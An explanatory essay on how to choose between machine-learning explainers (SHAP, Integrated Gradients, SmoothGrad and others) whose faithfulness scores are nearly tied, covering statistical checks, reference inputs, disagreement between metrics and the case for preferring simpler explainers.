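# Choosing between explainers with similar faithfulness scores

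## Explainers, faithfulness scores and the tie between them

Many machine-learning models are too large for people to see why they made a given prediction. A neural network that scores loan applications returns a probability of default, but its weights don't readily show whether income or a past bankruptcy drove the result. Researchers have therefore built dozens of methods, called explainers, that work out which parts of an input a trained model's prediction depended on. Users have to choose among them, but the faithfulness scores that should guide the choice are often nearly equal. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the simpler explainer in such cases, as statisticians often do with models.

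The model $F$ is a trained predictor. It takes an input $x$, made up of features such as an income, a pixel or a word, and returns a prediction $F(x)$. An explainer is a method that takes the model and an input and returns an explanation for that input. The explanation is usually a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its importance, but some explainers return a set of features or a rule instead. Explainers and explanations are easy to confuse, and "simple" means something different for each.

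Several explainers work from the model's gradient. Gradient saliency scores each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, usually ignoring the sign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, shows how this can mislead with the one-feature model $F(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at 1, with a slope of 0.034, so the feature looks irrelevant. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a chosen starting point, the baseline, to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by its change from the baseline. With a baseline of 0, this recovers the full 0.993. SmoothGrad averages the plain slope over many copies of the input with random noise added. Its main setting is the noise level $\sigma$, and a larger $\sigma$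 averages over a wider neighbourhood.

SHAP removes features instead. It starts from an input with every feature missing and adds the features back one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's score is the average change in the output when it is added, which game theorists call the Shapley value. With 20 features there are about a million subsets to evaluate, so people use approximations such as KernelSHAP, which samples subsets, and DeepSHAP, which uses the structure of neural networks. LIME perturbs the input, runs the model on the perturbed versions and fits a simple surrogate to the outputs, typically a linear model with few terms. The fit gives more weight to versions close to the original, and the surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. Anchors returns a rule, such as "income below 20,000 and a previous default", and other inputs that satisfy the rule get the same prediction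 with high probability.

Unlike the other explainers, SAGE produces a single explanation for all inputs. It uses Shapley values to divide the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset among the features.

### Scoring an explanation without a right answer

A classifier can be checked against a labelled test set, but explanations rarely come with labels, and it is not obvious what a label would be. Sarpong and Commey use the model $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(0, 0)$ attributes half of that output to each feature. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it attributes all of the output to the second feature, since only that feature changes between the baseline and the input. Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines.

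Researchers can get around this by building test cases in which they define the correct explanation themselves. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), for example, defines it from the effects of intervening on features. Such test cases help to compare methods in a laboratory, but they don't provide the correct explanation for a real model.

Faithfulness scores measure how well an explanation fits the model's own behaviour. Researchers change the input, record how the output changes, and check whether the explanation fits the result. Two of the scores that Hill and colleagues used, inclusion AUC and exclusion AUC (area under the curve), follow a procedure that Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) applied to image classifiers in *FastSHAP*.

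1. Record the class that the model predicts for each original input.
2. Rank the features of each input by the explainer's scores, most important first.
3. Remove the top-ranked features a few per cent at a time, and after each step compute the share of inputs that still get their original class.
4. Plot that share against the percentage removed, and take the area under the curve.

A lower score is better, because removing the features that matter most should change predictions early. Suppose agreement starts at 100% and drops to 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% after removing the top quarter, half, three quarters and all of the features, as ranked by an explainer. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.36. With a worse ranking, agreement might drop more slowly, to 90%, 70%, 40% and 10%, which gives an area of 0.64. Inclusion AUC starts with all features removed and restores them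 in order of importance, so a higher score is better.

"Removed" needs a definition because most models cannot accept an input with missing values. Researchers usually replace those values with ones from a reference input, such as zeros or averages. Jethani and colleagues thought zeros were unrealistic for images and trained a second network to imitate the original model on partly hidden images.

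Both AUC scores use only the ranking of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, uses the numbers themselves. It treats the attribution as a forecast of how much the output will change, and measures the squared error of that forecast:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - \left(F(x) - F(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

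Here $\phi$ is the vector of feature scores and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input. The first term, $I^{\top}\phi$, multiplies each feature's score by the amount subtracted from that feature and sums the results. The second term is the actual drop in the output. The expectation averages over the changes the evaluator chose to test, and a perfect score is zero.

Suppose the model is $x_1 x_2$, the input is $(1,1)$, and the possible changes are setting the first feature, the second feature, or both to 0, each with probability one third. Every change lowers the output from 1 to 0. The table compares the two Integrated Gradients answers with gradient saliency, which gives $(1, 1)$.

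| Features set to 0 | Actual drop | Forecast from (0.5, 0.5) | Forecast from (0, 1) | Forecast from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Infidelity | | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

No attribution has zero infidelity here, because the two features affect the output only in combination, and a sum of separate scores cannot represent that. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.111, from the attribution $(2/3, 2/3)$.

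The explanations in the last two columns tie exactly, but one gives the first feature no importance and the other gives it as much as the second feature.

The result also depends on which changes the evaluator tests. If the evaluator removes only one feature at a time, saliency scores a perfect 0. If the evaluator always removes both features together, saliency is the worst of the three and the two Integrated Gradients answers tie at 0. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that gradient saliency is the best possible explanation for vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, and that SHAP, after rescaling by the input, is the best for subsets drawn with a particular weighting. Different faithfulness metrics can also rank the same pair of explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this problem.

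### One model, several candidates, nearly the same score

A practitioner usually has a fixed model and dataset and is choosing among several explainers, or among settings of one explainer, such as SmoothGrad at different noise levels. The practitioner computes a faithfulness score for each candidate and finds that the top scores are very close. Two explainers are tied when their scores differ by less than a margin chosen in advance.

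Such ties are easy to find. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, Hill and colleagues found four explainers with an inclusion AUC between 98.1% and 98.2%: DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$, and guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that blocks negative gradients as they pass back through the network. Jethani and colleagues tested eight explainers on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph dataset, and five had an inclusion AUC between 0.72 and 0.74, with confidence intervals that mostly overlap.

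Explainers with tied faithfulness scores sometimes return nearly the same explanations, which makes the choice between them less important. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) reports three methods, including SHAP and LIME, that all scored 0.980 on a price-prediction model, where removing features in random order scores 0.666. The score is related to exclusion AUC and depends only on the feature ranking, which was the same for all three methods. They differed in how much of the total weight they gave the top few features. A user who only wants to know which features matter most can use any of the three.

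Other explainers disagree about the features themselves. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explainers on four datasets. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of explainers gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. On a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their reoffending risk scores, 14 of the 15 pairs ranked features in opposite directions for multiple defendants. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements in their work. One interviewee described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

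Krishna and colleagues did not select explainers with tied faithfulness scores, so some of this disagreement may be between good explainers and bad ones. However, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both scored 0.73 on inclusion AUC in the Imagenette experiment, and Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001 between the same two explainers' pixel rankings for an ImageNet classifier. The studies used different classifiers, and the Imagenette experiment scored patches rather than single pixels, so these results only suggest that explainers with tied scores can disagree. The two-feature example above proves that they can.

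People who face this choice mostly improvise. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 practitioners said they encountered disagreements between explainers in their daily work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or the one from the most recent paper, and five described no way of resolving the disagreements. A method's reputation is a poor guide, because *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found in a controlled benchmark that no attribution method was best across all test conditions.

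### Hill and colleagues' rule

Hill and colleagues compare choosing an explainer to model selection, noting that "when two models achieve similar accuracy, the simpler model is generally preferred". By the same reasoning, they recommend using complexity as a tiebreaker: among explainers with similar faithfulness scores, and all else being equal, the practitioner should pick the least complex. They leave the user to decide how close two scores must be to count as similar.

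Complexity here means the complexity of the explainer. An explainer is a function from inputs to explanations, and one can think of it as an approximation to the model. On that view, an explainer whose output varies a lot over a dataset is more complex than one whose output hardly varies. The measure used, globalness, rises towards 1 as the explanations become more alike, so high globalness means low complexity. In the four-way tie on MNIST, the rule picks SmoothGrad, whose explanations varied least.

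### Three things called complexity

The word has at least two other uses in this field, and a practitioner who mixes them up can apply the rule to the wrong quantity.

Explanation complexity is how much a single explanation contains. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define it by the mental effort a reader needs, and observe that the formulas people use measure size in one form or another. For example, *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* reports that, on a model of retail orders, a version of SHAP needed ten features to cover 80% of its total weight, while a rival method needed six.

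Explainer complexity, the quantity in Hill and colleagues' rule, is how varied the explanations are across a dataset. It can vary independently of the size of each explanation. An explainer that picks out a single feature for every input, but a different feature each time, gives simple explanations that are about as varied as they can be. SAGE returns the same explanation for every input, so its explainer complexity is as low as possible, even though that explanation may spread its weight over a hundred features.

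The amount of computation an explainer needs is a separate matter, although computer scientists routinely call it complexity too. KernelSHAP took Jethani and colleagues 454 minutes to explain 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Their own FastSHAP, a network trained to output estimates of Shapley values directly, took 0.04 minutes, after 694 minutes of training. The two tied on inclusion AUC at 0.78, but differed widely on exclusion AUC, at 0.42 for FastSHAP and 0.64 for KernelSHAP. Making an explainer's output less varied doesn't necessarily change the amount of computation. Hill and colleagues always averaged SmoothGrad over 500 noisy copies of each input, so increasing the noise made the explanations more alike without changing the number of gradient calculations.

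## Checking that the scores really are tied

Two explainers with nearly equal faithfulness scores are not necessarily tied. Each score is an average over a sample of inputs, so it would differ slightly with another sample. The scores also depend on the reference input and the metric. It makes sense to check the sample first, because more data can settle whether the gap between the scores is due to sampling, but not whether it would change with a different reference input or metric.

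### Compare the explainers on the same inputs

The practitioner should fix the margin before seeing any scores. There is no standard value, but the margin should be the largest difference that the user would be happy to ignore. The score of a random ranking helps in judging how large a difference is. On the price-prediction model described earlier, a margin of 0.01 would be about 3% of the three tied explainers' gain over a random ranking.

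The next step is to score both explainers on every input, subtract one score from the other, and average the differences. This works for the AUC scores too, because the area under the average curve equals the average of the areas under each input's own curve. With $n$ inputs, a mean difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s$ of the differences, the 95% interval is approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

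The explainers are tied if the whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero. If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, one explainer is better. Otherwise, the comparison is undecided, and the practitioner needs more inputs.

Take an invented example with a mean difference of 0.004, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01.

| Inputs | 95% interval for the difference | Verdict |
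|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.006 to 0.014 | Undecided |
| 400 | −0.001 to 0.009 | Tie |
| 2,500 | 0.002 to 0.006 | Tie |

Some inputs give every explainer a low score, and subtracting the scores input by input removes this shared variation. Suppose each explainer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across inputs. If the practitioner treats the two sets of 400 scores as separate samples, the interval widens to between −0.010 and 0.018, which is too wide to show whether the explainers are tied.

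Papers often report "no significant difference" between two explainers, but this doesn't show that they are tied. It means only that the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. With 100 inputs, the interval in the example includes zero, but it also includes 0.013, which is more than the margin. An evaluator could get "no significant difference" between almost any two explainers by testing very few inputs. Large samples can cause the opposite mistake, because with 2,500 inputs the difference is statistically significant but still too small to matter.

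In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explainers on models that read scanned documents. They grouped explainers as "statistically indistinguishable" when a test found no significant difference between them. Thirteen explainers make 78 pairs, and correcting for that many tests makes it harder to detect a difference in any one pair. Explainers in the same group may therefore still differ. The groups are a reasonable place to look for ties, but the practitioner would still have to compare each interval with a margin.

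Document models also make it easy to overcount inputs. In FUNSD, a dataset used by Saifullah and colleagues, a scanned form has about 179 words, and the model makes a separate prediction for each. Scores from the same form probably resemble each other, so the almost 9,000 scores from 50 forms should not be counted as independent inputs. Averaging the scores within each form and setting $n$ to 50 avoids an interval that is much too narrow.

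Two explainers can each tie with a third but not with each other. Suppose the margin for a tie is 0.01. If A beats B by 0.008 and B beats C by 0.008, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C by 0.016. It is safer to compare every candidate with the top scorer and keep those that tie with it.

### Change the reference input

Two explainers can tie just because of the values an evaluator uses to replace removed features. Suppose the model is $F(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(1, 4)$, so the output is 7. Gradient saliency gives $(3, 1)$ and ranks the first feature higher. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(3, 4)$ and ranks the second feature higher. The table shows the output as the evaluator removes features in each explainer's order, and the area under the resulting curve (lower is better).

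| Reference input | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7, 4, 0 (area 3.75) | 7, 3, 0 (area 3.25) | Integrated Gradients |
| (0, 1) | 7, 4, 1 (area 4.00) | 7, 4, 1 (area 4.00) | Tie |
| (0, 3) | 7, 4, 3 (area 4.50) | 7, 6, 3 (area 5.50) | Saliency |

The model, the input and both explanations stay the same. Changing only the replacement value for the second feature can make either explanation win or make the two tie exactly.

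Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in large image classifiers. They scored more than a dozen explainers on a ResNet50 with 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, the mean, random noise, shuffled pixels and a local blur. Their main score was deletion, a version of exclusion AUC that tracks the model's raw output for a class instead of whether the predicted class stays the same. The ranking of the explainers changed substantially with the replacement, and it was just as unstable on a vision transformer.

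Picard and colleagues also analysed linear models, where the cause is easy to see. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, which favours explainers that take the value into account, such as Integrated Gradients. Adding random noise changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight, so they conclude that noise favours saliency and SmoothGrad. That conclusion needs correcting because their noise is always positive. Adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so starting with the features that have the largest weights would give the worst deletion score. The conclusion holds if the evaluator subtracts the noise. Whether the noise is added or subtracted, a feature's value no longer affects the best order for removing features.

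Rankings by insertion, the counterpart of inclusion AUC, looked much more stable on the ResNet50, but this isn't good evidence that insertion is more trustworthy. Insertion starts from an image in which everything has been replaced. Picard and colleagues measured how far each partly restored image was from the training images in the network's representation, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the model had trained on. An explainer can score well by quickly restoring whatever makes the image look normal. Deletion starts from the real image, and most of its score came from images fairly close to the training images.

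This matters for the ties on MNIST and Imagenette described earlier, because they were ties on inclusion AUC. Jethani and colleagues had trained their second network on partly hidden images to reduce this problem, but a practitioner who feeds such images to an ordinary classifier is using a model without that training. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't solve the problem either. Other researchers had proposed this combined score as a stable alternative, but Picard and colleagues found that its rankings also changed when they tried a wider range of replacements.

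No reference input clearly works for everything. A good one should remove the information in a feature without creating a strange input, but Picard and colleagues found that the standard choices trade one of these goals off against the other. Filling the gap realistically with a generative model can leave the information in place. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead construct an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, which gave a better trade-off than the standard replacements.

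Saifullah and colleagues instead tried different replacements on random features, measured how much each lowered the model's accuracy, and kept the one that lowered it least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra drop in accuracy probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. The risk, as the husky example shows, is that a replacement may lower accuracy only slightly because it fails to remove the information.

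The practitioner should repeat the paired comparison with at least two reference inputs that are likely to fail in different ways, such as the dataset average and values drawn from other real inputs. If the tie holds across them, it is probably not an artifact of the replacement values. If it doesn't, one reference input may still suit the practitioner's question better than the others. Sarpong and Commey accept an explainer's dependence on its baseline as long as the researcher states the baseline. The same reasoning applies to scores, because different reference inputs suit different questions. A bank that wants to know why an applicant fell short of approval has a reason to use the values of a barely approved applicant, and doesn't need the tie to hold for a reference input of all zeros.

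### Change the metric

Even with a large sample and a sensible reference input, explainers that tie on one metric may not tie on another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, there is a pair of explanations that the metrics rank in opposite orders. They prove that any two of three common metrics (infidelity, rationale sufficiency and comprehensiveness) are rank-non-equivalent.

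Rationale sufficiency and comprehensiveness both start from a selected set of features, such as the two with the highest scores. Rationale sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only those features are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are deleted, so higher is better.

The proof uses a model with four on-off features. With all four on, the model's score is 20. Switching off each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Here infidelity tests only these single removals.

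| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Rationale sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But feature 1 matters mostly in combination with features 3 and 4. When only features 1 and 2 are on, the model's score is 1, so the same explanation has the worst rationale sufficiency.

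The example also shows that explanations tied on one metric may not be tied on another. If scores within 2 points of each other count as tied, the explanations (2, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 4, 3) tie on rationale sufficiency, with scores of 13 and 14, but are 4 points apart on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues explain such reversals by breaking a metric into three choices the evaluator makes: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight existing metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of the eight are below.

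| Metric | Altered inputs | Response that counts in favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | Output changes by the amount the scores forecast | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Output falls more when the replaced features have higher scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features deleted | Output falls a lot | Single comparison |
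| Rationale sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Output stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in steps | Output is high | Average over steps |

The table makes it easier to predict which metrics will separate explainers that tie on another metric. For instance, multiplying every score in an explanation by ten leaves its faithfulness correlation unchanged but can make its infidelity much worse. Two explainers that differ only in scale will therefore tie on faithfulness correlation but may have very different infidelity. The reference input is part of the first choice because it determines what the altered inputs look like.

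### How far the metrics agree in practice

The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) looked for them in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, using a benchmark called LATEC. It covers 17 explainers, 20 metrics (11 of which measure faithfulness) and nine datasets of images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three kinds of network for each type of data. They computed 50 scores for each of the 7,560 combinations.

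Rankings often reversed between metrics. On images, Integrated Gradients came 5th of 17 on insertion and 14th on deletion. Occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how the output changes, came 3rd on a metric that also alters whole regions, but 16th and 15th on two metrics that remove individual pixels. According to Klein and colleagues, this happens because an explainer tends to score better on a metric that works in nearly the same way.

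They also tested whether an explainer's ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. Occlusion's faithfulness ranks on images never passed this test. KernelSHAP's ranks on all types of metric agreed in a large majority of cases, though on images this was mostly because it consistently ranked poorly, with faithfulness ranks from 8th to 17th.

Saifullah and colleagues have since reported more encouraging results than LATEC, which is from 2024. They tested their 13 explainers with 17 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness, on eight document datasets and four models. Five faithfulness metrics produced strongly correlated rankings, including rationale sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and a metric related to exclusion AUC. A sixth had correlations of around 0.5 to 0.65 with the others. Infidelity and monotonicity were uncorrelated with the rest.

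Part of the difference between the two studies may come from their designs. Saifullah and colleagues gave almost all of their metrics the same word and image-patch groupings and the same reference inputs that the explainers used. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, because no explainer is penalized for using larger pieces than the metric does. But it may also favor occlusion, which scored best overall, because occlusion and most of the metrics replace features with the same values.

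Strong correlations between metrics are of limited use for ties, because a practitioner with a tie is choosing among the top few explainers. Rankings of 13 explainers can correlate well because every metric puts the same poor explainers at the bottom, even if the metrics order the top three differently. In the document study, the three best explainers overall gave quite different explanations of the model. For one document classifier, attention weights put up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, while Integrated Gradients put most of them in the text.

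### Unreliable measurements or different claims

Researchers disagree about what these reversals mean. One view is that faithfulness is a single property that the metrics measure imperfectly. Klein and colleagues lean toward this view. They treat each metric as one perspective on faithfulness, and recommend using many metrics and reporting both an explainer's average rank and how much its ranks vary. Sarpong and Commey also advise using several diverse metrics and reporting the disagreements. Saifullah and colleagues go further and call infidelity and monotonicity unreliable in their setting.

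Shanklin and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes instead from ambiguity about what highlighting means. If someone highlights two words in a sentence, a reader could take this to mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words alone are enough to produce it, which rationale sufficiency tests. One claim can be true when the other is false, so better measurement would not make the two scores agree.

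They also argue that because they could rewrite each metric exactly, the metrics define different quantities and are not just noisy estimates of one quantity. This argument seems weaker. The height of a mercury column and the resistance of a wire are different quantities too, but people use both to measure temperature. Their case depends mainly on the argument from what an explanation claims. The four-feature example supports that argument because every number in it is exact, so measurement error cannot explain the reversals.

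Some metrics, however, aren't good tests of any claim. Monotonicity gave a score of 0 most of the time in the document study, because it returns only 0 or 1 and a little noise is enough to produce a 0. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to every explainer except the two based on attention. Metrics like these will produce ties whether or not the explainers are equally faithful. Infidelity's lack of correlation with other metrics is weak evidence against it by itself. Saifullah and colleagues computed infidelity by adding noise directly to the inputs, while their other faithfulness metrics replaced whole words and patches, so we should expect some divergence.

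Scoring a random attribution alongside the candidates helps to separate the two problems. If it ties with the real explainers, the metric doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones in this setting, so a tie between the explainers isn't evidence that they are equally faithful. If the metric does separate the real explainers from the random attribution, the practitioner can rerun it with more inputs and more random changes. If the disagreement then shrinks, it was mostly noise; otherwise, it is more likely to come from different claims.

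Averaging across metrics is useful when they are noisy measurements of the same thing. When they test different claims, the average depends on how many metrics of each type the evaluator happened to include. Klein and colleagues found that pixel-removal metrics produce similar rankings, so including three of them in an average counts roughly the same claim three times.

### When a tie on one metric breaks on another

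The practitioner should first check whether the scores reflect how the explainers were set up and run. Sarpong and Commey suggest a procedure for explainers that disagree, which also works for explainers with similar scores. The steps are to check that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compare their baselines, and then estimate each explainer's approximation error by rerunning it with more computation. KernelSHAP, for example, may score worse on a metric because it used too few samples.

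If the break remains, the right metric depends on what someone will do with the explanation:

- A reviewer who reads only the highlighted passages of a document needs those passages to be enough to support the prediction. Rationale sufficiency tests this.
- A developer who wants to know whether a model relies on a suspicious feature needs comprehensiveness, or another metric that removes the features the explainer picks out.
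- An analyst who uses the scores to forecast how the output will change needs infidelity, computed on the kinds of change the analyst expects.

Suppose explainers A and B tie on rationale sufficiency, but A is clearly better on comprehensiveness. A is then the better choice for the developer, and simplicity isn't needed as a tiebreaker. For the reviewer, the two are still tied, and the difference in comprehensiveness is worth reporting but needn't decide the choice. If both uses matter, A is the better choice because it serves the reviewer equally well and the developer better. If B were better on rationale sufficiency and A on comprehensiveness, the practitioner would have to decide which use matters more, or use a different explainer for each. Choosing the simpler explainer in that case would hide a trade-off in faithfulness.

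These checks are much more convincing if the practitioner chooses the metric and the reference inputs before computing any scores. LATEC has 11 faithfulness metrics, and Picard and colleagues tried 11 replacements. Someone who searched through that many combinations could probably find one that favours a preferred explainer, or just as easily one that makes it look tied with a better explainer.

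## Why the simpler model is preferred, and which reasons apply to explainers

If two explainers remain tied after the checks on sample size, reference input and metric, Hill and colleagues would choose the simpler one. They argue by analogy with model selection and cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. But statisticians have several reasons for preferring simple predictors, and some of these depend on having a limited set of examples with noisy labels. Someone who can query a model as often as they like is rarely in that situation.

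### How statisticians penalize complexity

Vapnik's argument starts from the fact that training error is too optimistic. A learning algorithm searches a class of possible predictors for one that fits the training examples, and a large class is likely to contain one that fits them by luck. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain how Vapnik corrected for this. With high probability, every predictor $h$ in the class satisfies

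$$L(h) \le \hat{L}(h) + \epsilon$$

Here $L(h)$ is the error rate on new examples and $\hat{L}(h)$ is the error rate on the training examples. The correction $\epsilon$ shrinks with the number of training examples and grows with the class's capacity, meaning how flexibly the class can fit any set of labels. A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of suitably placed points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Vapnik's rule is to arrange the classes from simple to complex and choose the predictor with the lowest sum of training error and $\epsilon$.

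A standard version of the correction for a class of $N$ predictors and $m$ training examples is $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(N/\delta)/(2m)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For example, there might be 1,000 training examples and two classes of predictors, with a 2.5% chance of failure accepted for each class.

| Predictors in the class | Lowest training error | Correction | Bound on the true error |
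|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ | 8% | 7.3 points | 15.3% |
| $2^{100}$ | 3% | 19.1 points | 22.1% |

Although the larger class fits the training examples better, the smaller class has a better guarantee on true error. The correction to training error depends on the size of the class searched, not on the predictor chosen. If someone picks a single predictor before looking at the data, its training error is a fair estimate of its true error, however complicated the predictor is.

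The Akaike information criterion (AIC) makes a similar correction for formulas with fitted parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{\ell}$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $\hat{\ell}$ is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted formula assigns to the data. A lower AIC is better. If a formula with three parameters has a log-likelihood of −120 and one with six has −118, their AICs are 246 and 248, so the smaller formula is preferred. In large samples, the log-likelihood on the data used for fitting is higher than on new data by about $k$ on average, because the parameters partly fit noise. The three extra parameters would therefore have to improve the log-likelihood by more than 3 to justify including them, but they improve it by only 2.

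The one-standard-error rule, from 1980s work on decision trees, chooses the simplest candidate whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. In cross-validation, the analyst repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Suppose a tree with 30 leaves has the lowest error, 12.0%, with a standard error of 0.8 points, and a tree with eight leaves has an error of 12.6%. The rule selects the smaller tree. It doesn't assume that this tree is more accurate, and the best estimate is that it is slightly less accurate. This is the rule most similar to Hill and colleagues', because it uses complexity only to settle near-ties on data not used for fitting.

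A fourth approach measures complexity in bits. The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to state it in a fixed language. At most $2^b$ rules can have descriptions of $b$ bits or fewer, so it is unlikely that one of these few rules would fit a large dataset by luck. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the resulting guarantee. If the shortest rule that fits all $n$ training examples takes $b$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error is at most

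$$\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 1,000 examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.1% for a 40-bit rule and 8.6% for a 120-bit rule. When no rule fits perfectly, the analyst adds the bits needed to correct each rule's mistakes to the rule's own length and chooses the rule with the lowest total.

### Simpler predictors may be easier to use without being more accurate

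In *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. Under the first, the simpler of two predictors with the same error on new data is preferable because simplicity is valuable in itself, for instance because people can understand the predictor more easily. Under the second, the simpler of two predictors with the same training error will probably have a lower error on new data. Domingos accepted the first version and rejected the second.

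Hill and colleagues' comparison of two models with "similar accuracy" fits either version. If accuracy was measured on training data, simplicity may be evidence about which model will do better on new data. If it was measured on new data, the models are already known to perform about equally well there, so preferring the simpler one needs some other justification.

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a limited form of the claim about accuracy. Someone who wants a guarantee that training error is close to true error should search a simpler class of predictors, because simpler classes have stronger guarantees. This argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. But the guarantee is only that the algorithm will find nearly the best predictor in the class, and if the class is too simple, even the best predictor may be bad. The analyst therefore has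 to use knowledge of the problem to limit how far to simplify.

The economist Charles Manski objects to Occam's razor more broadly. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he argues that "simplicity" is vague and that there is no serious basis for thinking simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Dominitz and Manski (2025) make the same objection in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, though they also quote Sterkenburg's remark that the learning-theory argument needs no such assumption. Manski and Sterkenburg therefore disagree less than they appear to, since Sterkenburg is defending a way to get a guarantee and Manski is mostly attacking the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

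Manski also asks whether choosing one hypothesis by its simplicity leads to good decisions, when a scientist could instead report the predictions of every hypothesis that fits the evidence. The same question applies to explainers. When two tied explainers give different answers about whether a bankruptcy counted against a loan applicant, one being simpler is not evidence that it is right. A developer can look at both explanations and investigate the difference. A bank that has to send the applicant one letter must choose, but its reason for choosing the simpler explainer would have to be practical, such as ease of reading or checking.

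### What double descent changed

Modern neural networks made the claim about accuracy harder to defend. The traditional picture is a U-shaped curve, in which error on new data falls as a predictor gains parameters and then rises as the predictor starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error peaks when the predictor has about as many parameters as there are training examples, then falls again as the predictor gains more parameters. Large networks can fit every training example and still predict well, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls benign overfitting. Past the peak, a network with more parameters often predicts better.

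Two replies from 2025 defend a preference for simplicity by changing how to measure it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces double descent with simple linear predictors, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to neural networks. Bounds based on VC dimension don't account for it, but other bounds do, including those that weight each predictor before any data arrive. Under these bounds, a very large class of predictors can have a good guarantee if the algorithm returns one that had a high weight. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, explain the second descent in Bayesian terms and argue that it is compatible with Bayesian methods' tendency to favour simpler models when possible.

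Sterkenburg and colleagues are not convinced by the general strategy. Classical theory proves results about the simplicity of a class of predictors, but the newer accounts often appeal to the simplicity of a single predictor, such as its small weights or short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem links those properties to good predictions.

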